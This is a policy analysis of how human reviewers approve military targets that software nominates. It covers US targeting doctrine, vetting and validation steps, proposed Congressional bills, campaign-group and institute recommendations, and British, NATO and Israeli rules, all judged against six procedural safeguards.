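# Procedural safeguards for human approval of targets nominated by algorithms

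## How a target suggested by software reaches a human for approval

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack and with what means. The target may be a building, a piece of equipment, an organisation or a person. Intelligence staffs have long compiled target lists by hand and still do much of that work, but in recent years several armed forces have adopted decision-support systems, which are software that gathers data and suggests or ranks options for a person to decide on. Journalists and researchers have reported their use for targeting by Israel in Gaza, by both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and by the United States. A nomination is a proposal to put a particular person, object or place on a list of targets to strike. Whether it comes from software or an analyst, a human normally has to approve it before anyone fires. Its reviewers may include analysts,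 lawyers, targeting officers and commanders, and how much they can check depends on the procedure they work under.

The United States publishes its procedure in unusual detail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out a cycle of six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. The phases can overlap, and staff often go back a step. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) has the same six phases but cites newer editions of some supporting instructions, so deadlines and quotas from the older editions may have changed. NATO uses a similar cycle but defines targets more broadly, and the United States has reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations.

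### One nomination, step by step

An invented example, a warehouse where an enemy may be storing rocket parts, illustrates the real steps. Before anyone looks at the warehouse, the joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in the operation, issues guidance on which kinds of target matter most, how staff must identify them and who else may validate them. Satellites, drones, intercepted communications and informants supply data about the area. Collection managers decide where to point the sensors.

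A decision-support system then analyzes the data. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes software that filters and flags information, forecasts events such as troop movements, or recommends actions, which can include nominating targets. When the target is a person, the suggestion may rest on a correlation between their daily habits and those of people already under suspicion. The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and cut strike planning from hours or days to minutes. Blanchard and Bruun also list later uses of software in choosing munitions, estimating harm to civilians, and tracking the target. A nomination could therefore pass several checks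 that all draw on the same data.

The next step is target development, which turns a suggestion into a documented case. Analysts open an electronic folder on the warehouse and record its location, its function, its importance to the enemy, nearby civilian objects and the sources for this information. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) requires the command to have a quality-control process that reviews the folder independently and, if it is weak, returns it to its author with an explanation. The standards also warn, in bold type, that carelessness at this stage can in extreme cases have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies, a, warning highlighted in Aftergood's *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (2016).

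A folder that passes is ready for vetting, a check that the intelligence behind a nomination is accurate and current. The command sends the folder to intelligence agencies, by default the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Each agency examines the case within its own discipline and votes to concur, concur with comments, "nonconcur" or abstain. An agency that nonconcurs must give its reasons, and one with no expertise or intelligence on the target abstains. The routine deadline in the 2016 standards is ten working days, but a command with an urgent need can ask for an answer within 48 hours or sooner. A command must justify sending more than about 20 candidates in one session.

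The agencies vote only on whether the folder describes the warehouse correctly. Operations staff and lawyers then carry out validation, checking that the vetted target is lawful and fits the operation's orders and aims. A legal adviser recommends for or against the target and proposes restrictions, and then the commander, or a senior officer with delegated authority, decides. Validation happens twice, first to make the warehouse a valid target for planning and later for engagement.

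The weak point in this division of labour is that the lawyer and the operations officer start from the analysts' description of the target, which the commander is not required to have vetted. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the importance of vetting "cannot be overstated" and advised commanders against skipping it, but left them free to do so. Two years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff called vetting "optional". They reserved it for targets that the commander thinks staff might easily mischaracterise or that might have both civilian and military uses, and they added that an agency's response does not restrict the commander's authority to strike. They reasoned that if agencies had to vet everything, the risky cases would get too little attention. This is a fair argument, and it gets stronger as software nominates more targets. A system that nominated 100 targets a day would fill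 five vetting sessions of 20 targets each day.

While planners match weapons to the warehouse, trained and certified staff estimate the harm to civilians. Doctrine forbids them to base the decision on the numbers alone, and if the expected harm exceeds the command's threshold, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The estimate can only be as accurate as the information in the target folder. If a family has moved into the warehouse and nobody has recorded it, the estimate will omit them, however carefully staff model the blast and fragments.

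After targets are validated, the commanders of the air, land and sea components nominate them for a given period. Staff merge the nominations into one prioritized draft list, which the joint force commander approves, rejects or amends. At this level, one signature usually covers the whole list, and the warehouse is one line among many.

The units that receive the order plan the mission in detail. They must check that the target is still at the location recorded in its folder and still worth striking, and identify it before they fire. Former military officials told Albergotti that reviewers also look over planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and have older and newer satellite images compared if anything looks odd. This routine drew attention after an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. After a strike, analysts assess the damage, how the weapon performed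 and the harm to civilians, and recommend whether to attack again. Their findings can improve later nominations.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The warehouse is a case of deliberate targeting, in which a force strikes targets that it has planned in advance. Planners have a fair amount of time. According to Albergotti, US Central Command maintains target lists that go back decades, and a fixed installation can be on one for years before a war. The danger is that the information becomes outdated. The Joint Chiefs of Staff address this with a cut-off date for the intelligence behind each target. After that date, the target is supposed to come off the list until the staff vet and validate it again.

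Dynamic targeting deals with targets that a force finds during the operation, such as a mobile missile launcher that has just left its shelter. It normally takes place within the current 24 hours, and the time available depends on how long the target stays exposed. Crews and staff follow a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The "target" step alone includes validation, the legal check, the choice of weapon, the estimate of civilian harm and the decision whether to strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold dynamic strikes to the same general standards of diligence but accept that staff may know less about the target. An aircraft with both sensors and weapons can sometimes carry out every step, with much less outside coordination and approval.

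Planned and short-notice attacks overlap. For example, a force may plan an attack on a known commander months ahead and carry it out at an hour's notice when he appears. Albergotti reports that the American military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, which reviewers have the least time to check.

### The duty to verify and the empty signature

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection. They must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible given the military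 and other circumstances, so the law does not fix how many minutes verification must take or how many sources it must use. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law that binds every state.

The duty falls on people, and defenders of decision-support systems often cite this when critics worry about errors in the software. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) describes their reasoning that mistakes in the output are not critical because a human verifies each one. She doubts it, because forces have reportedly used such systems for tasks as central as nominating targets. Blanchard and Bruun write that if the software misidentifies a civilian as a threat, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. Preventing that harm then depends on whether the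 person is in a position to disbelieve the output.

The more nominations a reviewer must decide in a shift, the less time there is for each. An officer who decides 100 in eight hours, without a break, has 4.8 minutes for each. At 20 seconds each, the pace that Israeli intelligence officers reportedly described for some approvals in Gaza, the same officer could decide 1,440. Commanders who want a higher operational tempo (the rate at which a force plans and carries out strikes) can add reviewers or let each one spend less time per nomination, but training new reviewers is slow.

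More time helps little if the reviewing officer sees only a name and a score, which give her no grounds for objecting. To find a mistake, she would need the intercept, image or phone record behind the score, with its date, and some idea of how the software weighed the evidence. With many machine-learning systems, even the designers can only partly explain this weighting.

Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. Even a reviewer with plenty of time and the whole file may defer to the system, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that he can become a "passive approver" of its recommendations. They add that the fault may lie in the system's design rather than with its user. An interface that first shows a recommendation and a button to accept it encourages a different kind of review from one that first shows the evidence.

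Human approval can still be more than a formality. Software that sorts the material can save a reviewer hours of reading and leave more time for judgement, which Blanchard and Bruun describe as one of its purposes. Commanders decide whether to use that time for closer scrutiny or for more strikes.

### Six safeguards and where they act

The proposals for making approval a real check come down to six procedures. In roughly the order in which a nomination would meet them, they are:

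- Corroboration: confirmation of a nomination by a source or analyst that does not depend on the first. It acts during target development and vetting. Two agencies that concur after reading the same intercept have not corroborated anything.
- Workload cap: a limit on how many nominations one reviewer may decide in a given period. It acts from vetting through to approval. The guideline of about 20 candidates per vetting session is a loose relative, since it counts by session and a command can exceed it by giving a reason.
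- Minimum review time: a rule that no one may approve a nomination before spending a set time on it. It acts at validation and approval, and in dynamic targeting it competes directly with the minutes for which the target stays exposed.
- Red team: a group whose task is to find what is wrong with a plan, a system or a target list. It can test the software before a force relies on it, and the list before the commander signs.
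- Dissent channel: a protected way for a member of the targeting staff to object and have the objection answered. It should be open at every step until the weapon leaves. An agency's vote to nonconcur comes near it, but that vote belongs to an institution and concerns only the intelligence.
- Last check: a fresh look for civilians at the target shortly before the weapon is released. It acts during execution. A crew can confirm that it has found the right warehouse and still miss the people beside it, so identifying the target is not enough.

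Evidence on these procedures comes from written rules, calculations, experiments and the records of past campaigns. Written rules show what a force has told its staff to do, but not whether they do it. Calculations can estimate how much a second source or a check of a sample of the list would add, provided their assumptions hold, especially that the two sources' errors are independent. Experiments can isolate the effect of a single change, such as an extra minute of review, but usually in tasks where mistakes don't kill anyone. Campaign records come from people under real pressure, but the enemy, the rules and the weapons all change at once, so it is hard to attribute results to any one procedure. Some of these records, from Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2019, also predate the common use of target-nominating software, so they are direct evidence about human review but apply only by analogy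 to the review of software's suggestions.

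## What has been proposed, and by whom

Proposals for controlling military AI usually require human judgment without specifying how much time a person should have to exercise it. But in April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed that Congress pass a law giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon carries out a lethal attack. (Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human input once activated.) Commanders could waive the rule if the mission required it, with notice to Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

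### A minimum of five seconds

ARI bases the figure partly on a 2017 laboratory study of how quickly people in automated cars grasp the traffic around them. It reads the research as showing that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that they keep improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time adds less and less. But a driver has the whole scene in front of her, while a reviewer may have to open an intercept, check its date and compare it with an image. There is little reason to expect the benefit of extra time for that work to level off after seven seconds.

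ARI's five-second minimum fits badly with some of its other evidence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The battery's operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. ARI concludes that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot take in a recommendation and override it. It concedes that five seconds is at the low end of what human judgment needs, and that operators also need training, a display that shows the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. The stronger part of the proposal may be its default that a person stays in the decision unless someone can justify removing them.

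ARI wrote its rule for weapons that fire by themselves. Its five-second minimum would constrain hardly anyone if applied to a target list. An officer could approve 5,760 nominations in an eight-hour shift, four times as many as at the 20 seconds per target reported from Gaza. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran. At five seconds each, one person could approve 1,000 targets in under an hour and a half.

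A useful rule for target lists would need a much longer minimum review time. It would also have to specify whether that time applies to each nomination or to the whole list, whether it counts the lawyer's time or the commander's, and whether a file left open on an unattended screen counts as review. The exemptions would need rethinking too, because a missile in flight leaves no time for deliberation, while a warehouse that has been on a target list for years can normally wait another hour. Legislators could set a long minimum for deliberate targeting and a short one, or none, for dynamic targeting, but staff in a hurry would then have a reason to label planned strikes as dynamic.

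An added step can also fail because the person taking it doesn't understand its effect. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human action. A tactical director then ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, but the system automatically engaged a second friendly aircraft.

### What campaigners and institutes recommend

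Human Rights Watch would go much further than a delay. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in Geneva that June, calls on states to disclose what part AI plays in their use of force, and to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they meet certain conditions. They would have to exclude unreliable data and data gathered in breach of human rights. Their systems would have to be predictable and reliable, with outputs that people can explain and trace. The speed and scale of operations would have to stay within the "cognitive capacities" of the people using the software.

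The condition about cognitive capacities is in effect a workload cap with no number. A force could meet it only if someone first established how many nominations a person can properly examine in a shift. The scope of the moratorium is also unclear. Software that nominates a target is plausibly the "basis" for a decision to strike it, but the moratorium may or may not cover a program that only sorts images or ranks targets that analysts have found. A strict reading would stop much of the present use of systems such as Maven, while a loose one would let a force carry on by describing the software as one input among several.

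The briefing also contains a legal argument that could matter even if no state adopts a moratorium. Commanders must verify targets only as far as is feasible, so they can plead lack of time. Human Rights Watch replies that a force cannot use this excuse if it created the time pressure by choosing a faster method of warfare. If military lawyers accepted this, a staff with 1,000 nominations and one day to review them would have to cut the list, add reviewers or take longer. The argument is weaker when the enemy creates the time pressure, as with a launcher that is about to fire.

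Academic recommendations on decision-support systems are less specific. In a note published by The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Dorsey recommends training throughout a system's life to counter bias and loss of skill. She also calls for safeguards to ensure that humans weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but she doesn't specify them. Her warning about anchoring, in which the first figure a person sees pulls later judgments towards it, implies one possible safeguard. Commanders who see the software's casualty estimate first may only adjust around that number, so a procedure could require them to record their own assessment before seeing it.

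Dorsey also fears that the casualty thresholds above which a strike needs higher approval turn a judgment into arithmetic. A minimum review time could have the same effect if reviewers came to treat it as the normal time.

Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), focus on where states should negotiate. When they wrote in 2025, no international forum was dedicated to decision-support systems. States could add the subject to existing talks on autonomous weapons, which have a decade of expertise but a narrow mandate. They could also start a separate process, which would take longer and might produce contradictory rules. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider a dedicated process and commission research. They don't propose review times or caps.

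They also report a position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that would need no new treaty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The ICRC argues that this duty covers decision-support software that forms part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons. States have not yet dealt with the question systematically. Lawyers conducting such a review could examine how much time users will have and what they will see on the screen, but they would assess the system in advance, not individual nominations.

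Dorsey quotes a 2024 ICRC warning that algorithms trained on overly permissive targeting rules will cause civilian deaths faster and on a larger scale. Longer review would do little to prevent those deaths if the reviewers applied the same rules.

### The bills before Congress

In June 2026 three Democratic senators in the United States introduced more detailed bills that relate to the approval of nominated targets: Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* and Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*.

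Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal covers target-nominating software most plainly, since it classes target recommendation for lethal operations as a "high-consequence" use of AI. Before forces used such an application in operations, an official no lower than an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve it in writing. The Pentagon would notify Congress 15 days before the first use, or up to 48 hours after it in extraordinary circumstances. The official would approve the application rather than each target it nominates, so the software could nominate any number of targets after a single approval.

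The people responsible for the system's use would need training, the practical ability to override or stop it, and access to the information behind significant recommendations "to the extent technically feasible". That exception could be wide for machine-learning systems. They would also need procedures for escalating uncertain or anomalous outputs for further human review. Escalation would direct attention to doubtful nominations without slowing the rest, but only if someone notices that they are doubtful. ARI warns that a model trained on data from one theatre of war can produce wrong answers with full confidence in another. Such a nomination would look like a good one and would not be escalated.

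Defense One reported in *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) that Gillibrand's bill had no co-sponsors when she announced it, and that her office planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence bill.

Schiff would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements", however much AI contributed to the choice of target. The commander would be the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system. Naming someone in advance makes it harder to blame the software afterwards. But a commander who answers for a whole class of strikes is unlikely to have examined many of the nominations herself.

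Schiff's bill also comes closer than the other two to addressing review time. Testers "may" examine how operators respond, to ensure that they have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation, but tests with a realistic civilian presence are mandatory. Changing "may" to "shall" would require the Pentagon to find out, before fielding a system, how long proper review takes, and the results could be the basis for a minimum review time.

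The bill would require senior officials to review AI weapon systems before development and again before fielding, but they would not have to review semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Human approval matters most for these weapons, though they would still have to undergo testing. It is unclear whether a stand-alone platform such as Maven counts as a "weapon system", although the bill's definition of a semi-autonomous system includes cueing targets to operators and ranking them.

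Schiff and Kelly would both require records of target selection data, the system's decision logic and its operators' actions. If the records included times, an investigator could see how long an officer spent on a nomination and whether he opened the file. An investigation would come too late for people harmed by the strike, but the prospect of one would give officers a reason to review nominations carefully. Kelly's requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves room for a force to keep fewer records.

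Kelly's bill would also create a repository of incidents, including cases in which a system selected a target contrary to the commander's intent and nobody attacked it. This may be the bill's most useful provision for judging how well human approval works, because a record of near misses would begin to show how many bad nominations reviewers stopped, which counts of strikes and casualties don't show.

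Kelly's bill would let operators report concerns about a system's reliability or interface without fear of reprisal. Schiff's bill would protect whistleblowers who report misuse or safety problems and give them confidential and anonymous channels, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Both schemes are mainly for complaints about the technology. An analyst who believes that a target is a school needs an answer before the strike, and an anonymous report is unlikely to produce one in time. Kelly's bill would also have a red team test autonomous weapons against jamming, spoofing and other manipulation before the Pentagon fielded them, but the team would not search target lists for mistakes.

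The most concrete text on corroboration is the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Tom Barrett introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years after enactment. Missile defence would be exempt. Sofia Guerra of the campaign group Win Without War, which supports the bill, warned of "rubber-stamp approvals" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

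Much depends on what counts as a source. An analyst who looks at the same satellite image as the software is not AI, but he adds no corroboration. An old entry in a target database might also qualify, even if the software had drawn on it. To close these gaps, Congress would have to require an independent source, and probably a recent one. The five-year limit is also hard to justify if the aim is to catch false or outdated data, since a more accurate model could still rely on a bad record.

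### The defence bill and what it leaves open

Standalone bills like these often never leave committee. Their sponsors have a better chance of passing the proposals as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. Just Security examined the House and Senate versions in the summer of 2026, shortly before the two chambers were due to vote.

Section 1647 of the Senate version covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. The Pentagon would have to design and use them so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Those commanders and operators would need to be able to supervise, intervene in or stop the use of force, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the context in which the weapon operates. The Pentagon would sort systems into two tiers of risk, each requiring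 its own level of human judgment. It would also test the systems in realistic conditions and keep a repository of failures. The Senate version also provides for training in how to question and override a system's output. Under section 1653, the Secretary of Defense would issue regulations to keep the use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command.

Section 1524 of the House version would instead make the Pentagon update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, with requirements that also cover AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. That description covers software that nominates targets. The revised policy would have to address human responsibility, audit trails, testing, training and human intervention. Officials could include review times or workload caps, but according to Just Security, the section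 does not require them to.

None of these sections was final. Once each chamber has passed its own version, leaders from both negotiate a compromise and can drop or rewrite any provision. The compromise usually comes to a vote in December or January.

Just Security found that nearly every Senate proposal includes some form of human control, but that the bills do not specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs for that control to work. They also do not address the pace and scale of operations, so an operator who must validate hundreds of recommendations in a hurry could satisfy the bills' general language while checking very little. Just Security adds that the American military tends to resist restrictions on pace or scale, which may help explain why senators have found it easier to agree on responsibility than on how much time a review should take.

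Congress also has good reason to keep numbers out of a statute. A bridge and a named person in an apartment block need different amounts of review, and Congress cannot foresee every operation. But it could require commanders to set a minimum review time and a workload cap for each operation, record them, and explain any departure. Commanders who know the campaign would then choose the numbers, and investigators would have a record to check.

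### The case for acting earlier

Some argue that the final approval is a poor place to look for errors, because the software and analysts have already selected and interpreted the evidence and the reviewer usually has the least time of anyone involved. ARI, which also proposes the five-second rule, shares this view. It regards brittle and opaque software as a design problem rather than an operator's problem, and wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a document listing its training data and any gaps in them, the conditions in which it has passed tests, its known failures and its unsuitable uses.

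Maven's history gives this some support. ARI recounts that its image-recognition component was initially trained on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan and proved of little use in Ukraine until it had images from there. In early tests, according to Just Security, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Those results are old and the software has changed since, but they illustrate how testing can reveal a pattern that a reviewer would struggle to discover from one high-confidence nomination at a time. A commander who knew the figures could keep the software away from snowy terrain.

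Just Security also proposes human control earlier, when software helps develop targets, for example by analysing people's daily habits. It points out that the bills concentrate on the decision to attack and do little about this earlier stage. A mistaken inference would enter the target folder then.

Human Rights Watch notes that formal methods of verification are hard to apply to systems that use AI, so developers rely mainly on simulations and operational tests, which can provide only partial evidence. Data from one war may be a poor guide to the next. A certificate also becomes less reliable as the developer updates the software, so Kelly's bill would require retesting after significant updates to the autonomous weapons it covers.

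Some design improvements make human approval easier to do well, so better design is not a substitute for approval. For example, a contract could require the display to show the date of the newest image beside every nomination. Tests before the contract would not reveal that a family had since moved into a targeted warehouse, but a reviewer who saw that the latest image was two years old could ask for a newer one.

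## What armed forces have written into their own rules

Armed forces can change how they approve targets without waiting for a legislature. The United States publishes more of its rules than most countries do. Some of these rules bind commanders more firmly than others. Statutes rank highest, then directives and instructions from the Secretary of Defense (whom the government has also called the Secretary of War since September 2025), which the whole department must follow. Instructions from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff rank third, and doctrine, which describes how forces should normally operate, ranks last. The Pentagon's inspector general called joint doctrine "official advice only and not directive" (Department of Defense OIG, 2026).

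This ranking matters for vetting, the closest American equivalent to corroboration. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called vetting optional in a 2018 publication, but even firmer wording there would only have been advice. They reissued the publication in September 2024 to include lessons about civilian harm, so the wording may have changed. Validation has a stronger basis because department policy requires compliance with the law of war, and a commander cannot waive the requirement that the target be lawful.

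In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on another revision of the targeting doctrine. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian summary of that report, says that an operator currently always makes the decision, but the new text allows for a move to systems in which AI initiates action while a human supervises. Its drafters argued that the speed of future combat and adversaries' progress in AI might require this. A Pentagon official said that current technology does not select and strike targets by itself. Under such systems, a strike would go ahead unless a reviewer stopped it, so a minimum review time before approval would no longer apply.

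### The civilian harm plan and Instruction 3000.17

Much of what the United States has written about mistaken targets comes from a reform that began in January 2022, when the Secretary of Defense ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm. The Department of Defense issued the *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* that August, with 133 actions under 11 objectives and a deadline of September 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the plan captured 61 of the 68 recommendations from nine earlier studies.

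The plan provided for several new kinds of staff. Civilian environment teams would help commanders understand the civilian side of an area. In the hypothetical warehouse case, such a team might know that displaced families had begun sleeping in industrial buildings, which an analyst working on one target folder could easily miss. Civilian harm assessment cells would examine what strikes had done to civilians, and red teams would help prevent mistaken identifications.

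In December 2023 the Department of Defense made many of these ideas standing policy in Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response*. The instruction requires the combatant commands, which run American military operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, to have guidance and processes for reducing civilian harm in both deliberate and dynamic targeting.

The guidance must include criteria for positive identification, which means establishing with enough certainty that an object or person is the intended target. The criteria must cover the sources of the identification and how sure staff must be of the target's location and function. This is the closest the instruction comes to requiring corroboration, but a command could write criteria that accept a single source.

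Commands must also maintain no-strike lists, which name hospitals, schools and other places that forces should not attack unless those places lose their legal protection. Intelligence staff, allies, other government departments and aid organisations can suggest entries. A no-strike list can stop a bad nomination whatever the software's confidence in it, provided that someone has recorded the building correctly on the list. Commands also need a method for estimating harm to civilians, with expert advice if a target may contain chemical, biological or nuclear material.

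The instruction leaves the commands to decide most of what these processes contain. It mentions red teaming only as an example of how they might reduce misidentification, including from cognitive bias (a systematic error of judgement, such as seeing what one expects to see). A command could arguably comply with training alone. The US Joint Special Operations Command developed its own training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals and preparation for deployment.

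The action plan was more ambitious, describing red teaming as an independent function that continues throughout targeting and is sometimes a deliberate step in the cycle. The instruction made the Army responsible for a school that would be the department's main provider of red-team training. The Army revived an earlier school and held the first course, of roughly six weeks, in the late summer and autumn of 2023.

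Instruction 3000.17 binds the Defense Department, but the department wrote that nobody can use its requirements to claim a right against the United States in court. It also wrote that the requirements do not reflect an understanding of what treaties or customary law demand. Commanders "should" go further than the law requires, for example by setting stricter standards of identification, but only as they think appropriate. A later defense secretary could rewrite most of the instruction, although a statute requires the department to have a policy on civilian casualties.

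### How certain is certain enough?

Two American commands that both require "positive identification" can demand different amounts of evidence. The action plan required the Joint Staff to standardise the terms for levels of certainty, which it did by copying the terms from its intelligence doctrine into other publications. The inspector general objected that the Joint Staff had not set the level of confidence an officer needs before treating a target as positively identified.

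The Joint Staff replied that the plan had never asked it to do that. It has a good case on the wording, because Instruction 3000.17 also calls only for standard terminology in doctrine. But shared terms are of limited use if one command would strike on "moderate confidence" and another would send the same folder back. Machine-learning models add another problem, because a score of 80 does not automatically correspond to any of the analysts' terms. The Department of Defense OIG's *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, a separate advisory from February 2026, made two recommendations, but the final report is classified.

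### Directive 3000.09 and software that only recommends

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no numerical standard for "appropriate" and does not require a person to approve each target, although people often cite it as the rule that keeps a human in control. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

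This policy at best marginally covers a program that lists targets but fires nothing. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the House proposal to extend the directive to mission planning a "big change", which suggests that the current text does not cover it. People also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of starting again.

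Better definitions would settle which systems the directive covers, but it would still not specify how carefully anyone must review their output. An officer who approves a nomination in five seconds has exercised some judgement, and the directive contains no clear standard that an investigator could use to call it too little.

### Rules in Britain, NATO and Israel

Britain's wording is similarly open. Its Joint Service Publication 936, from November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. The article compares the British and American wording and notes that formal doctrine does not yet give units procedures to follow. It offers five draft procedures, which no army is obliged to use.

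NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. These phrases give an officer with 100 nominations no guidance on how many to review in one shift. Member states can build on the principles in their own rules, but neither NATO nor the Netherlands appears to have published a procedure specifically for reviewing targets that software nominates.

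Israel's stated procedure comes closer to a rule that software output must be corroborated. In April 2024, responding to press reports about a system called Lavender, the Israeli military said that its directives require analysts to examine targets independently and verify that they meet the relevant legal definitions and the military's own restrictions. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces were free to attack. On this account, analysts must confirm the system's output before a strike.

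The military has not published the directives, so outsiders cannot tell whether rereading the software's own sources would count as an independent examination, or who may shorten that examination when there are too many targets. The reported 20-second approvals are hard to reconcile with the stated procedure.

### The red card

Each member of a military coalition has its own laws, rules of engagement and political limits, so it may send a senior officer, often called the red card holder, to the headquarters that assigns targets. When the coalition proposes a target for that country's aircraft, the officer checks it against the national rules, usually with a legal adviser. If the officer refuses, the country's aircraft do not carry out the strike. Britain and the Netherlands both had red card holders in the air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, which largely predated target-nominating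 software.

The coalition's commander cannot overrule the refusal, which makes the red card stronger than an American agency's vote to nonconcur. The red card keeps the officer's country out of the strike, but the people at the target may still be attacked, because the commander can give the strike to another member's aircraft. The commander can also drop the strike or change it to meet the objection, and the officer's own government can reverse the refusal.

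Red card holders also depend on what their partners share with them. A Dutch officer who knows that Dutch rules forbid attacking a certain kind of building can refuse with confidence. But if American analysts have recorded a school as a depot, the officer may have no separate intelligence that would reveal the mistake. The red card therefore works better for disagreements about rules than for factual errors, unless the officer can demand the underlying evidence. Governments could strengthen it by requiring the officer to refuse any strike for which a partner withholds that evidence.

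### Which of the six safeguards exist

None of these forces is known to have adopted a minimum review time or a workload cap for nominations, though classified orders or the rules for a particular operation could contain one. The forces have partly adopted the other four safeguards, usually in a form a commander can adjust.

| Safeguard | Where adopted | Binding or advisory | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
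| Corroboration | United States: vetting by intelligence agencies | Advisory | The commander |
| | Israel: independent examination by analysts | Binding, according to the military | Unknown, as the directives are unpublished |
| Workload cap | None known; the United States has a guideline of about 20 candidates per vetting session | Advisory | The command, if it justifies a larger number |
| Minimum review time | None known | Not applicable | Not applicable |
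| Red team | United States: 2022 plan and Instruction 3000.17 | Commands must work to reduce misidentification; red teaming is one suggested method | The command can choose another method |
| Dissent channel | Coalitions: the red card | Binds the coalition as to that country's forces | The officer's own government |
| | United States: an agency's vote to nonconcur | Advisory | The commander |
| | Individual staff members: no dedicated channel known | Not applicable | Not applicable |
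| Last check | United States: crews confirm the target before firing, and forces adjust to new information about civilians | Binding in part, but adjustments are only "to the extent practicable" | The commander judges what is practicable |

The last row describes a weaker requirement than a fresh check for civilians. Instruction 3000.17 requires forces to respond to relevant information about civilians, but neither it nor the legal duty to call off a mistaken attack sets a fixed time when someone must look for that information.

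### The American apparatus since 2025

By late 2024 the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the 166 positions planned for its civilian harm programme and was turning to the technical work, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group (CIVIC, 2024). The inspector general later judged that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed six or seven of the 11 objectives (the report's summary and appendix give different counts). It had only partly completed the rest, including the objective on misidentification and cognitive bias.

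The programme already had problems. Its steering committee did not assign lead offices for the actions until December 2024, after the plan's last year had begun. Commands struggled to hire qualified people, and only a few had exercised their civilian harm assessment cells. Most commands had not carried out any recent strikes, so they had little experience to draw on when writing their own guidance.

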